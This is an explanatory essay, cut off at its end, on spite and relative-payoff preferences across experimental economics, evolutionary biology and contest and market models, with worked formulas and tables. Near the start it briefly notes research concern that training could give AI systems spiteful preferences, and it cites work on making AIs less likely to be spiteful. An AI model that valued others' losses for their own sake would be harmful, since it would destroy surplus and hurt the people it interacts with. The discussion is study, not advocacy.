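# Spite and relative-payoff preferences: how they deter exploitation and how they destroy surplus

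## What spite is and how it differs from envy, rivalry and punishment

Spite is the willingness to take a loss in order to inflict one on somebody else. Suppose two strangers have 10 units of money each, and one can pay 1 to make the other lose 6. If she pays, she has 9 left, he has 4, and the other 7 units go to nobody. Economists call this money burning, which means destroying another participant's earnings with no monetary gain to oneself. Someone who cared only about their own money would never pay to do it. *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová, 2025) reports that the share of people who burn money ranges from under a tenth to almost half in published experiments, where burning costs little or nothing.

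Spite also puzzles evolutionary biologists, since natural selection should eliminate animals that give up resources to hurt a neighbour. More recently, some AI researchers have begun to worry that training could give AI systems a preference for harming others. In all these fields, spite is closely related to the relative-payoff preference, which means caring how far ahead of others one is as well as how much one has.

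### The act and the motive

"Spite" can refer to an act or a motive. A spiteful act lowers both the actor's own payoff and someone else's, where payoff means what an agent materially receives, in money, points or offspring, regardless of how it feels about the result. An agent has a spiteful preference if it values another's loss for its own sake, at least under some conditions. The qualification about conditions comes from *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), whose definition covers vengeance as well as plain malice.

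Spite and punishment can each occur without the other. A landlord might sue a tenant over a small debt, and spend more on lawyers than the debt is worth, so that the other tenants will pay on time. Both parties are poorer on the day of the judgment, but the landlord has no desire to make the tenant suffer and would have been just as happy if a stern letter had worked.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to destroy the proposer's 8, which is a spiteful act whoever does it. But Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) found in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* that two quite different groups do this: fair-minded people, who also divided money fairly when they alone controlled the division, and spiteful people. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues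 (2017) found a similar split in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*. Some of the people who rejected bad offers also paid to punish those who had treated a third party badly, and were generous in other games. The rest rejected bad offers made to themselves but did not punish third-party offenders, and they behaved selfishly in other games. Calling this second group spiteful seems a little hasty, since a selfish person with a temper would act the same way.

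Whether an act counts as spite also depends on the period over which its effects on the actor are measured. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) distinguish evolutionary spite from psychological spite. Evolutionary spite leaves the actor worse off over its whole lifetime and benefits only its relatives; examples are extremely rare. Psychological spite leaves both parties worse off in the short term and is done for the sake of the harm itself, whether or not it benefits the actor later. They also point out that many experiments let people destroy a partner's money for free, which is not spite on the standard definition because the actor gives nothing up.

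### The spite weight

A simple formula captures the motive:

utility = own payoff − s × the other's payoff

Here s is the spite weight. Giving up 1 to destroy 6 of the other's payoff changes this utility by −1 + 6s, so the agent takes the offer whenever s exceeds 1/6. More generally, the agent will give up 1 whenever doing so makes the other lose more than 1/s.

With s = 0, the agent cares only about its own payoff. This is the textbook benchmark, though Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude from their review of the evidence that purely self-interested people are a minority. With s between 0 and 1, the agent dislikes losing a unit more than it likes the other losing one, so whether it harms the other depends on how much damage it can do for each unit it gives up. An agent with s = 0.1 has a spiteful preference but still turns down the 1-for-6 offer, because it wants more than 10 units of damage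 for each unit it gives up. With s = 1, the agent cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. It is a pure relative-payoff maximiser, for whom (10, 10) and (0, 0) are equally good. A negative s would describe goodwill.

The formula is a simplification because it measures what others materially receive, whereas Macé and colleagues define spite as a drive to frustrate what others want. A victim who does not care about the money can lose it without being frustrated.

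### One offer in three situations

Nobody can observe s directly, and several other motives sometimes produce the same burning. Making the 1-for-6 offer from three starting points distinguishes most of these motives. In each pair below, the chooser's own payoff comes first.

| Motive | Equal: (10, 10) to (9, 4) | Behind: (10, 16) to (9, 10) | Ahead: (10, 4) to (9, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Burns if s > 1/6 | Burns if s > 1/6 | Burns if s > 1/6 |
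| Inequality aversion | Never burns | Burns if dislike of being behind > 0.2 per unit | Never burns |
| Caring only about being first | Burns | Does not burn | Does not burn |
| Retaliation | Only after provocation | Only after provocation | Only after provocation |
| Instrumental punishment | Only if later behaviour will change | Only if later behaviour will change | Only if later behaviour will change |

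The spiteful agent's row is the same in every case because its gain from burning doesn't depend on its starting position. With s = 0.5, burning raises its utility by 2 whether it starts equal (from 5 to 7), behind (from 2 to 4) or ahead (from 8 to 10). The last case shows spite most clearly, because the agent pays to harm another party that already has less, has done nothing wrong and ends up in debt.

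Inequality aversion is a dislike of gaps between payoffs, usually stronger when one is behind than when one is ahead. The usual formal version comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two people it reads:

utility = own payoff − α × (how far one is behind) − β × (how far one is ahead)

At most one of the last two terms is nonzero, because nobody can be both behind and ahead of the same person. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. If a person with these preferences starts out equal, burning costs her 1 and puts her 5 ahead, which she dislikes or, if β = 0, does not mind, so she refuses. When she is behind, burning shrinks the gap from 6 to 1, so she burns if 5α exceeds 1, which gives the threshold of 0.2. When she is ahead, burning costs her 1 and widens the gap from 6 to 11,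 so she refuses again.

α has no upper limit in the model. At α = 4, a person who is behind will give up a dollar to cost the other just 1.25 dollars, and Fehr and Schmidt think bargaining experiments show that at least some people are this averse to being behind.

Envy mostly belongs in this row. *The emergence of human prosociality* describes envy as a feeling of unhappiness at another's good fortune, which may or may not lead to a motive to reduce the other's welfare. The α term measures the strength of that motive. An envious person need not mind being ahead, so pure envy is the case where β = 0, and it produces the same three choices as inequality aversion.

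Fehr and Schmidt say they believe some people enjoy being ahead (β below 0), but they leave them out because such people have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments they set out to explain. If β is allowed to be negative, the inequality formula can also represent spite. For any s below 1, the spite formula ranks outcomes exactly as the inequality formula does with α = s/(1 − s) and β = −s/(1 − s). At s = 1/6 this gives α = 0.2 and β = −0.2, so the two thresholds in the table are the same. An observer who sees a person choose only when behind therefore cannot tell spite from inequality aversion. The two differ in the sign of β, which affects only choices made when the person is level or ahead.

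Rivalry, in the narrow sense of wanting to come first, produces a different pattern. A person who cares about rank above all, and about money only after that, burns when the two are level, because finishing at 9 against 4 breaks the tie. When she is behind, one purchase would leave her at 9 against 10, still second, so she keeps her money. If she could make two purchases, she would make both and finish at 8 against 4. When she is already ahead, she has no reason to burn. A relative-payoff maximiser with s = 1 is also a rival, but she cares about the margin, so she always burns at this price.

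### Retaliation and punishment

In the last two rows of the table, the choice to harm depends on history or the future, so the starting payoffs do not matter. The retaliator looks to history and wants to hurt whoever has wronged him. The instrumental punisher looks to the future. She harms someone only to change later behaviour, whether the target's or a bystander's, and expects to get the 1 back that way. In a final meeting with no witnesses, the retaliator still burns, while the instrumental punisher keeps her money.

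Biologists often define punishment by its results instead. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, use Clutton-Brock and Parker's three-part definition: one individual cheats, the victim accepts a temporary loss to lower the cheat's payoff, and the cheat then cooperates more, which leaves the victim better off. A victim who attacks a cheat in blind rage is therefore punishing it if the attack has these effects. The resulting cooperation need not be benign. Jensen (2010), in *Punishment and spite, the dark side of cooperation*, notes that punishment can intimidate others into doing almost anything.

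Raihani and Bshary also suspect that much of what researchers record as punishment is competition. In most laboratory games the fine is larger than the fee, so each punishment improves the punisher's position relative to the target even if the target never changes behaviour. The 1-for-6 offer has this property, since every purchase moves the gap by 5 in the buyer's favour. Theft makes the two motives harder to separate because it both provokes the victim and leaves him with less than the thief. As *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* points out, a person who harms others purely to gain status would harm thieves more than honest partners whenever the theft had left him poorer, even if he had no desire for revenge.

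One way round this is to hold the outcome fixed and vary how it came about. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, gave captive chimpanzees the chance to knock food away from another chimpanzee. They did so when the other had stolen the food from them, but not when they merely had less. This matches the retaliator's row in the table. Watson and colleagues contrast these results with an experiment in which capuchin monkeys removed a better-off partner's food equally often however the partner had got it, and they interpret the capuchins' behaviour as spite. The table gives reason for caution, because an inequality-averse animal also takes food from a partner who has more. To show anything beyond inequality aversion, capuchins would have to remove a partner's food when they had as much or more themselves.

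Staněk and colleagues applied similar reasoning to 300 students, who could each destroy half of a partner's money. Doing so was free, so that even a weak motive would show. Each student chose once without knowing what the partner would do, once for each choice the partner might have made, and once against a richer partner who could not act. Staněk and colleagues classified students who destroyed money every time as spiteful. They classified those who destroyed money only in retaliation, and spared the inactive rich partner, as reciprocal, and those who retaliated and also destroyed the rich partner's money as inequality-averse. The design does not separate a wish to harm from a wish to finish first, and the "spiteful" category includes both. No student faced a partner known to be poorer, a case in which the two motives would have led to different choices.

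### Kinds of spiteful preference

The title of the chimpanzee paper treats vengeance and spite as opposites. Macé and colleagues count vengeance as a kind of spite if the agent wants the harm for its own sake and not as a deterrent. The disagreement is about words, and the cases can be described using the spite weight s. An agent with generalised spite has a positive s towards everybody. A vengeful agent has s = 0 until somebody wrongs it or breaks a norm, and then s becomes positive towards the offender. An agent with spite towards a group has a positive s only towards its members.

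In humans, the conditional kinds seem to be much more common. Macé and colleagues describe a general, unconditional wish to seriously harm others as rare, the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing as ubiquitous, and hostility to outsiders as somewhere in between. The student experiment also fits this pattern: 1.7% of subjects burned unconditionally and 45% burned reciprocally. A person can therefore have a spiteful preference for years and never act on it if the occasion doesn't arise.

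### Protection and waste

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. The burning game has two Nash equilibria when its players are reciprocal, one in which both burn and one in which neither does. How much money is left can therefore depend on what the players expect of each other.

A strategy or preference is evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant cannot displace it once everyone has it. Knowlton and Parker (1979), in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, showed that spite can be evolutionarily stable, but that only a small amount of it is stable in large populations.

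The surplus is the total gain available to the parties if they waste none of it. In the ultimatum game, it is the sum to be divided, and a rejection destroys all of it.

The threat of rejection can also protect a responder from a bad deal, because it gives the proposer a reason to offer a decent share. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, simulated populations playing a reduced ultimatum game in which the proposer offers either half or a tenth. When players met at random, about 29% of offers in the evolved populations were fair. When players met unlike types somewhat more often than chance, spiteful players, who offered a tenth but rejected that offer from others, could survive, and the share of fair offers rose to about 61%. But most of these populations still included spiteful players, and when two of them meet, they destroy everything they could have divided.

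## Why small or local competition can favour harming others

Natural selection depends on relative success. A type of animal can lose offspring and still become more common if its competitors lose more. When there are few competitors, selection can therefore favour harming one of them at random, even if the attacker has fewer offspring as a result.

### The basic inequality

Take a population of N individuals who leave one another alone, and suppose that a single mutant pays c to inflict a loss of h on some other member at random. The mutant's payoff falls by c. The victim's falls by h and nobody else loses anything, so the mutant's N − 1 rivals lose h/(N − 1) each on average. The mutant comes out ahead of its average rival, and its type gains ground, when

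h/(N − 1) > c

The burning offer had c = 1 and h = 6. In a population of 5, the mutant loses 1 while its rivals lose an average of 1.5, so harming spreads. In a population of 7, the rivals' average loss is also 1, so selection is neutral. In a population of 20, the rivals lose an average of about 0.32, so selection removes the mutant.

A population in which everyone harms is much poorer than a peaceful one, so one might expect a peaceful mutant to do well there. At N = 5 it does badly. It saves the 1 that harming costs, but all four of the others may pick it as their victim, and its expected loss is 6. Each harmer pays 1 but has only three other harmers to fear, so its expected loss is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The same arithmetic works for any number of harmers:

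| Harmers among the 5 | Payoff of a harmer | Payoff of a peaceful member | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | 7 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −3 | 14 |
| 3 | −4 | −4.5 | 21 |
| 4 | −5.5 | −6 | 28 |
| 5 | −7 | – | 35 |

Harmers have a payoff 0.5 higher than non-harmers in every mixed population. Selection therefore increases their number until everyone harms, although each additional harmer destroys another 7 units. In the last row of the table, everyone has −7 instead of 0.

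The lead exists because an individual never meets itself in a contest, so a mutant faces a slightly different mix of opponents from everyone else. Neill (2004) describes this general effect in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*. If a type harms whoever it meets, its members benefit because each faces one fewer opponent of that type than individuals of other types do.

### Hamilton's negative relatedness

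The biologist W. D. Hamilton reached the same condition in 1970 through genetics. He had earlier explained altruism with what is now called Hamilton's rule: a costly act spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between actor and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the actor. If r and b are both negative, their product is positive, so a harmful act can satisfy the rule. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001) report in *Spite* that Hamilton at first thought selection could not favour spite, and changed his mind after discussions with George Price.

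Relatedness can be negative because it compares the recipient's chance of carrying the actor's gene with that of a random member of the population. Suppose one individual in a population of five carries a mutation. The mutation's frequency is 0.2 in the whole population but 0 among the other four, so they are less likely than average to carry it. Foster and colleagues use the formula (recipient's frequency − population's frequency) / (actor's frequency − population's frequency), which here gives (0 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = −0.25.

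In a population of any size N, an individual's relatedness to a random other member is −1/(N − 1). Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) show this in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* by retracing Hamilton's argument. Substituting this relatedness and b = −h into Hamilton's rule again gives h/(N − 1) > c, without assuming any family structure.

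### Stable strategies in finite populations

The usual definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes an infinite population. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to finite ones and found that a stable player acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. The smaller the population, the stronger this tendency. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, puts the condition as a formula. When everyone else plays the stable strategy, no alternative gives a player a higher value of

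own payoff − average payoff of all the others

This is a relative-payoff preference, or at least looks like one, since an animal can act on the comparison without understanding it. Because the comparison is with the average of N − 1 rivals, each rival gets a spite weight of 1/(N − 1). The weight is 1 with two individuals, 0.25 with 5, and about 0.05 with 20. At N = 7, where selection was neutral, it is 1/6, which is the threshold for accepting the burning offer.

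Biologists had already argued about a possible case in nature. In 1977 Verner suggested that birds might shut rivals out by defending larger territories than they need. Rothstein answered in 1979 that such a trait would spread very slowly in all but the smallest populations and could never be stable. Knowlton and Parker's model in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* shows that the trait can be stable, though it supports Rothstein's point about population size.

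In Patel and colleagues' reworking of the model, a territory holder loses a fraction a of its breeding output for each unit of territory, and each unit leaves less room for others. The stable territory size is 1/(aN), where N is the population size, so the holder wastes a × 1/(aN) = 1/N of its output, whatever the value of a. That is a fifth in a population of 5 and a thousandth in a population of 1,000.

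### Large populations and local rivals

In a well-mixed population of 1,000, harming spreads only if the harm is more than 999 times what the harmer loses by inflicting it. Removing a competitor reduces competition for everyone who remains, so the harmer gets only a tiny share of the benefit but bears the whole loss. Patel and colleagues compare this benefit to a public good.

Whether competition favours harming others depends on how many others an individual competes with, and that number can be small even in an enormous population. Ireland considers a population of N players who play in games of n and copy strategies that do well anywhere in the population. The average payoff of a player's opponents in its own game then gets a weight of (n − 1)/(N − 1). For games of four, the weight is 1 if the population contains only those four players, and 3/39, or about 0.08, if it contains 40. Ireland's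 main examples are firms in a market, where a larger weight means higher output and lower prices.

*Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models the most local case, in which competition is between two individuals. Members of an infinite population meet in random pairs. In the standard model, an individual's chance of being replaced depends on how its average payoff compares with other types' averages. Here, it depends at least partly on the two scores in that particular contest. Selection then acts as if each individual's payoff were its own score minus α times its opponent's, where α runs from 0 (only average success matters) to 1 (only the contest matters). This makes α a spite weight, and it does not depend on population size.

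Morgan and Steiglitz illustrate this with the Hawk–Dove game. Two Doves share a resource worth V equally, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight and get (V − C)/2 each, where C is the cost of the fight. Let V = 1 and C = 2. An individual that plays Dove against a Hawk gets 0 and the Hawk gets 1. If it plays Hawk instead, both get −0.5. Fighting back therefore lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and its opponent's by 1.5, a ratio of 1/3. Their formula for the value of α at which Hawks take over completely, (C − V)/(C + V), also gives 1/3. In the standard model, the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, with an average payoff of 0.25. Once α reaches 1/3, the population becomes all Hawks, and each gets −0.5.

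Their simulations used 1,000 individuals with V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, for which the threshold is 0.2:

| α | Hawks among 1,000 at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 667 |
| 0.1 | 815 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 |

Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, because success against the wider population usually matters too. For small α, the share of Hawks rises by a fraction of about 2α, so even an α of 0.05 would increase their share by roughly a tenth.

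Imitation among acquaintances can have the same effect. In the model of *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, agents choose whom to visit and copy partners who earn more than they do. Whether a victim has reason to copy a spiteful agent depends on how many contacts the victim has, not on the number of agents in the network. Suppose a spiteful agent earns 0.8 from a visit instead of 1 and leaves its partner with 0.2. If the partner has two other interactions worth 1 each, its average is about 0.73, so it has reason to copy the agent that harmed it. With six other interactions, its average is about 0.89, so it does not.

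In animals, competition is local when groups are small and the young mostly stay where they were born. Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006), in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, model an unlimited number of groups with n breeding adults each. A fraction m of the young move to another group, after which the young harm any immigrants they meet, and the survivors compete for the n breeding places. Harming spreads when

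c/h < (1 − m)² / (n × [1 − (1 − m)²])

If the harmer loses 1 unit for every 6 the victim loses, harming spreads in groups of 5 when fewer than about 33% of the young migrate, and in groups of 20 when fewer than about 12% do. At the same ratio, harming a random victim was not worthwhile in a population of 20. Harming can spread in groups of that size in this model because individuals can recognise immigrants, who are less likely than neighbours to carry the same genes.

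Many bacteria release toxins that kill other strains but spare their own. In the bacterial model from *Spite versus Cheats*, such spite does best when competition is mostly local and the spiteful strain is neither rare nor dominant in its patch. Presumably a rare strain gains little from killing because most of the survivors belong to other strains, and a dominant strain gains little because it has few competitors left to kill.

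### When cooperation is worth more

The inequality implies that raising the benefits of cooperation can help spite. Forber and Smead showed this in 2014 with a game that should be easy for cooperators. A player gets b from a prosocial partner but only 1 from a spiteful partner, who withholds the benefit. Withholding it lowers the spiteful player's own payoff by a, whatever the partner does, so two players do best when both are prosocial.

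*Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) states that selection nevertheless favours spite when b > a(N − 1) + 1. This is the inequality from the start of the section, (b − 1)/(N − 1) > a, where the harm is the withheld benefit, b − 1, and the cost is a. A larger b favours spite because refusing to cooperate then does more damage to the partner. With a = 0.1, spite is ahead once b passes 3.4 in a population of 25, or 10.9 in a population of 100.

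Heydon looks for a way to stop spite taking over by changing what happens when two players of the same type meet. In one version, two spiteful players who meet suffer an extra loss, for example because they fight. Selection then favours spite only if b exceeds the old threshold by more than that loss times the number of other spiteful players. The first spiteful mutant is unaffected because it has no other spiteful players to fight. With a = 0.1, N = 100, b = 26 and an extra loss of 1, spiteful players still invade, but their advantage disappears when there are about 16 of them, so the population ends up mixed instead of entirely spiteful.

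In Heydon's other version, two prosocial players who meet get an extra benefit, as hunters might by killing larger prey together. This protects an established prosocial population well. With an extra benefit of 1 and the same a and N, the first spiteful mutant would start to spread only if b were above about 109. But rare prosocial players seldom meet each other, so at b = 26 a few of them cannot displace an established spiteful population. Which type prevails then depends on which was established first. Heydon describes both versions as partial solutions, which seems right.

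### Whether this counts as spite

Hamilton's account of spite focuses on the victims, but in 1975 E. O. Wilson proposed another, in which spite spreads because it benefits a third party related to the actor. Foster and colleagues give the example of honeybee workers, which destroy eggs laid by other workers. Those eggs would have grown into their nephews (relatedness 0.15), and the colony instead raises their brothers, the queen's sons (relatedness 0.25). The workers are effectively sterile, so destroying the eggs barely reduces their own reproduction.

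Wilson's version of spite requires a beneficiary, so one might object that it is really an indirect form of altruism. Lehmann and colleagues prove that this objection applies to all spite. They measure fitness as the number of offspring that reach adulthood. A population of constant size has a fixed number of places for adults, so changes in fitness must sum to zero. An act that lowers the fitness of both actor and victim must therefore raise someone else's.

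Their illustration has two grey and two white adults with two young each, and room for four of the young to survive. A grey adult gives up one of its young to destroy both young of a white adult. Five young, three of them grey, are left to compete for the four places, so each has a 4/5 chance of surviving. The actor now expects 0.8 survivors instead of 1, the victim expects none, and the other two adults expect 1.6 each. The actor's loss of 0.2 and the victim's loss of 1 equal the two gains of 0.6. One of those gains goes to the other grey adult, a relative of the actor, so the act is both spiteful towards the victim and altruistic towards a relative. Hamilton and Wilson therefore described the same process, Hamilton by the harm to the victim and Wilson by the benefit to a third party.

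Patel and colleagues raise a harder objection, that indiscriminate harm is not spite. They too count surviving offspring, and they include the actor's benefit from weaker competition. Suppose that every member of the original population produces 20 young, and that a mutant gives up 1 of its own to destroy 6 of another's. At N = 5 there are 93 young competing for 5 places, and the mutant's 19 can expect to win 19 × 5/93, or about 1.02, of those places. Without the harm, the mutant could expect exactly 1. At N = 7 the figure with the harm is exactly 1, and at N = 20 it is about 0.97. The mutant's type spreads only when the harm gives the mutant more surviving offspring of its own, so the act is selfish.

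Patel and colleagues prove more generally that, without some way of aiming harm at less related individuals, selection favours only harm that benefits the actor. Many supposed cases of animal spite seem to benefit the actor. Foster and colleagues list gulls that kill their neighbours' chicks without eating them and male bowerbirds that wreck other males' bowers, and both probably reduce the competition that the attackers or their young will face. Male fig wasps fight over the females inside a single fig, and they fight much more intensely when there are fewer males. Patel and colleagues consider this extreme selfishness, provided that the wasps do not spare their relatives.

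The same act can change category as the migration rate changes. In Lehmann and colleagues' model, with groups of 5 and the 1-for-6 ratio of loss to harm, harming immigrants raises the parent's own fitness if fewer than about 15% of the young migrate. Between about 15% and 33%, it lowers the parent's fitness but still spreads because related neighbours gain.

Other biologists classify acts by their immediate effects and would still call the mutant spiteful, because it produces fewer young than it could have. The choice of definition does not affect predictions about which dispositions spread. Under either one, the mutant behaves as if it had a positive spite weight, and the population ends up poorer. The choice does matter for claims that spite occurs in nature, because showing spite in the strict sense requires evidence that the harmer never recovers the fitness it lost.

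Strict spite can evolve even in large populations if carriers of a gene can recognise non-carriers. Fire ant workers with a particular version of one gene kill queens that lack it. If the actor loses c to make the victim lose h, and the victim is always a non-carrier, Hamilton's rule implies that the gene spreads once its frequency exceeds c/(c + h), which is 1/7 when the actor loses 1 and the victim loses 6. The gene must first reach that frequency some other way, unless the actor loses nothing by doing harm, which is nearly true of sterile workers. Recognising kin is much less effective than recognising the gene itself. As Foster and colleagues point out, an animal's non-relatives usually make up nearly the whole population, so their genes are close to the average and relatedness to them is only very slightly negative.

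A more recent model complicates the rule that strict spite needs recognition. In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, individuals damage the local environment at a cost to themselves, and this harms whoever lives there later. They do not distinguish between victims, yet the trait can evolve even with 50 individuals in each place if dispersal is limited. This may not contradict Patel and colleagues, since distance and time could sort the victims by relatedness without anyone recognising them.

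### Selection against chance

All these conditions give the direction of selection but not its strength. In small populations, chance also strongly affects which type takes over. Biologists call this drift, and Neill's formulas, for instance, omit it.

In the Moran process, a simple model of evolution, one individual at a time reproduces with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Suppose each of five individuals starts with a payoff of 20, and a spiteful mutant gives up 1 to reduce others' payoffs by a total of 6. The mutant's descendants take over the population about 21% of the time, compared with 20% for a mutation with no effect. A peaceful mutant in a spiteful population succeeds about 19% of the time. If both mutations are rare and equally likely, the population is spiteful for about 53% of its history. That figure rises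 to about 63% if starting payoffs are 8, which leaves each individual with just 1 when everyone harms. Selection clearly outweighs chance only when the harm is large relative to what individuals already have.

Drift also accounts for part of Forber and Smead's result. To isolate it, they removed the advantage that spiteful players get from never meeting themselves. Prosocial players then always earn more than spiteful ones by a fixed amount, a, so selection never favours spite. But this difference matters less as everyone's income grows. With a = 0.1 and equal numbers of both types, it is about 7% of income at b = 2 and less than 1% at b = 26. In their simulations, the share of populations that became spiteful approached one half as b rose. This limit suggests that the populations began with equal numbers of each type, since a single mutant with no advantage would take over with a probability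 of only 1/N. Heydon finds that adding costs for spiteful pairs and benefits for prosocial pairs does not remove this problem either.

Harm may also reduce the number of survivors, which lowers N and makes the inequality easier to satisfy. But very small populations tend to die out, so Hamilton concluded in 1970 that the populations with the strongest selection for harming would seldom last long enough for anyone to observe it.

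## What relative-payoff maximisers do in contests, markets and auctions

In the burning game, nobody receives the lost money. Outside the laboratory, people who want to stay ahead of a rival more often lobby harder, sell more or bid higher. These actions can also leave both rivals poorer, but part of what they lose may go to somebody else. The amount of surplus that relative-payoff preferences destroy therefore depends on the kind of rivalry.

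### Contests for a prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model in which players compete for a fixed prize, as firms do when they lobby for a government licence. Each player chooses how much effort to spend and cannot recover it, whether or not it wins. In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so players who spend 30 and 10 have chances of 75% and 25%. The effort only affects who wins the prize, so all of it is wasted.

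Let the prize be 100, and let a player with spite weight s spend x while its rival spends y. The player's utility is

[100x/(x + y) − x] − s × [100y/(x + y) − y]

An extra unit of effort costs the player 1. It raises the player's expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)² and lowers the rival's by the same amount, since there is only one prize. The player values the two effects together at (1 + s) × 100y/(x + y)², and adds effort until this value falls to 1. If both players have the same s, they spend the same amount, and the condition becomes (1 + s) × 25/x = 1, so each spends 25(1 + s).

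Leininger (2008), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, solves the contest for any pair of spite weights. For a prize of 100, his formulas give:

| Spite weights | Efforts | Total effort | Net payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 37.5 and 37.5 | 75 | 12.5 and 12.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 44.4 and 22.2 | 66.7 | 22.2 and 11.1 |

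Two relative-payoff maximisers waste the whole prize, compared with half for two selfish players. They would also find it harder to agree to spend less. If both players have s = 0.5, each would prefer that they both cut their spending. At s = 1, whatever one player gains in relative terms the other loses, so no agreement can make both better off by their own standards. They are indifferent between spending 50 each and spending nothing and tossing a coin for the prize.

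With more players, selfish competition wastes more of the prize and relative-payoff preferences add less to the waste. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, applied Schaffer's stability condition to the contest with n players, so each player in effect maximises its lead over the others' average payoff. Total effort then equals the whole prize for any n. Selfish players spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is 50% with two players, 80% with five and 90% with ten, so relative-payoff preferences add 50%, 20% and 10% of the prize to the waste.

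Total effort can even exceed the prize if large efforts are more than proportionally effective. In Tullock's general version, a player's chance of winning depends on its effort raised to a power r. With r = 1.5 and a prize of 100, two selfish players spend 75 between them, while two relative-payoff maximisers spend 150. Each relative-payoff maximiser spends 75 for an even chance of winning, so it expects to lose 25. A player could avoid this loss by dropping out, but its rival would then win 100 after spending 75 and finish 25 ahead. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) shows that when players also choose whether to enter, this kind of overspending does not require r to be above 1.

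Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that such overspending would last. The usual explanation is that players imitate whoever did best, which he finds implausible when they would sometimes do better by staying out. His objection has some force for people, who can notice that they are losing money, but less for organisms that cannot leave the contest.

Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, objects to the term "overdissipation", economists' word for overspending. He argues that in nature a prize comes out of a common stock, so the winner's gain is the losers' loss. With two players and a prize of 100, the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100, so the difference between winning and losing is 200. Selfish players competing for that difference would spend exactly what relative-payoff maximisers spend on an ordinary prize of 100, and the total never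 exceeds 200. This helps explain the behaviour, but the waste is just as large. If the loser supplies the prize, the contest only transfers wealth between the players, so together they lose all the effort they put into it.

The last row of the table pairs a relative-payoff maximiser with a selfish player. The spiteful player wins two times out of three and earns twice as much as its rival. But it earns only 22.2, less than the 25 it would earn if both players were selfish. Its higher effort leads the rival to cut effort from 25 to 22.2, but the spiteful player gains less from that cut than it loses through its own extra effort.

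A player who wanted only money would therefore choose to be selfish, whichever of the two types it expected to meet. It would earn 25 rather than 22.2 against a selfish rival, and 11.1 rather than 0 against a spiteful one. A player who wanted only to beat its rival would choose spite in both cases. In Leininger's 2008 model, preferences evolve under these conditions. Players from a population of N meet in random pairs, each pair plays its equilibrium, and preferences whose holders earn more become more common. The stable spite weight is again 1/(N − 1). In a population of 5 it is 1/4, and each pair spends 62.5 in total.

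### Quantity competition between firms

Firms that compete in the same way can benefit people outside the contest. Suppose two firms make the same product under Cournot competition, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells. Let the price minus the cost of making a unit equal 12 minus the firms' total output.

Two selfish firms produce 4 units each. The margin on each unit is 12 minus total output, or 4, so each firm earns 16. If one firm raises its output to 5, the margin falls to 3, and that firm earns 15 while the other earns 12. A selfish firm would not do this, but a relative-payoff maximiser would, because it loses only 1 while its rival loses 4.

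A relative-payoff maximiser's lead equals the margin times the difference in output. If its rival produces 4, its lead is 3 at an output of 5, 4 at an output of 6, and 3 at an output of 7. Its best output is therefore 6, and calculus shows that this is true whatever the rival produces. When both firms produce 6, the margin is 0 and neither makes a profit.

If all firms have the same spite weight s, each produces 12/(3 − s). Buyers gain the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they pay, which in this market is half the square of total output.

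| s | Output of each firm | Margin | Profit of each firm | Buyers' gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 46.1 | 69.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Relative-payoff preferences are as ruinous for the firms here as in the contest, since they wipe out a joint profit of 32. But buyers gain 40, so total welfare rises from 64 to 72, the highest this market allows. In the reverse case, shown in the first row, firms with full goodwill towards each other (s = −1) behave like a cartel, and buyers pay higher prices. Whether spite destroys surplus therefore depends on whether buyers are counted along with the two firms.

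Spending in a contest can also be a transfer to someone else. If the players competed by paying bribes, an official would receive the 100 that they spend, and the loss to society would lie elsewhere. In a market, the buyers' gain may not last. Firms with fixed costs cannot survive on a margin of 0, and if one of the two closed, the other would have a monopoly.

### Imitating the most successful firm

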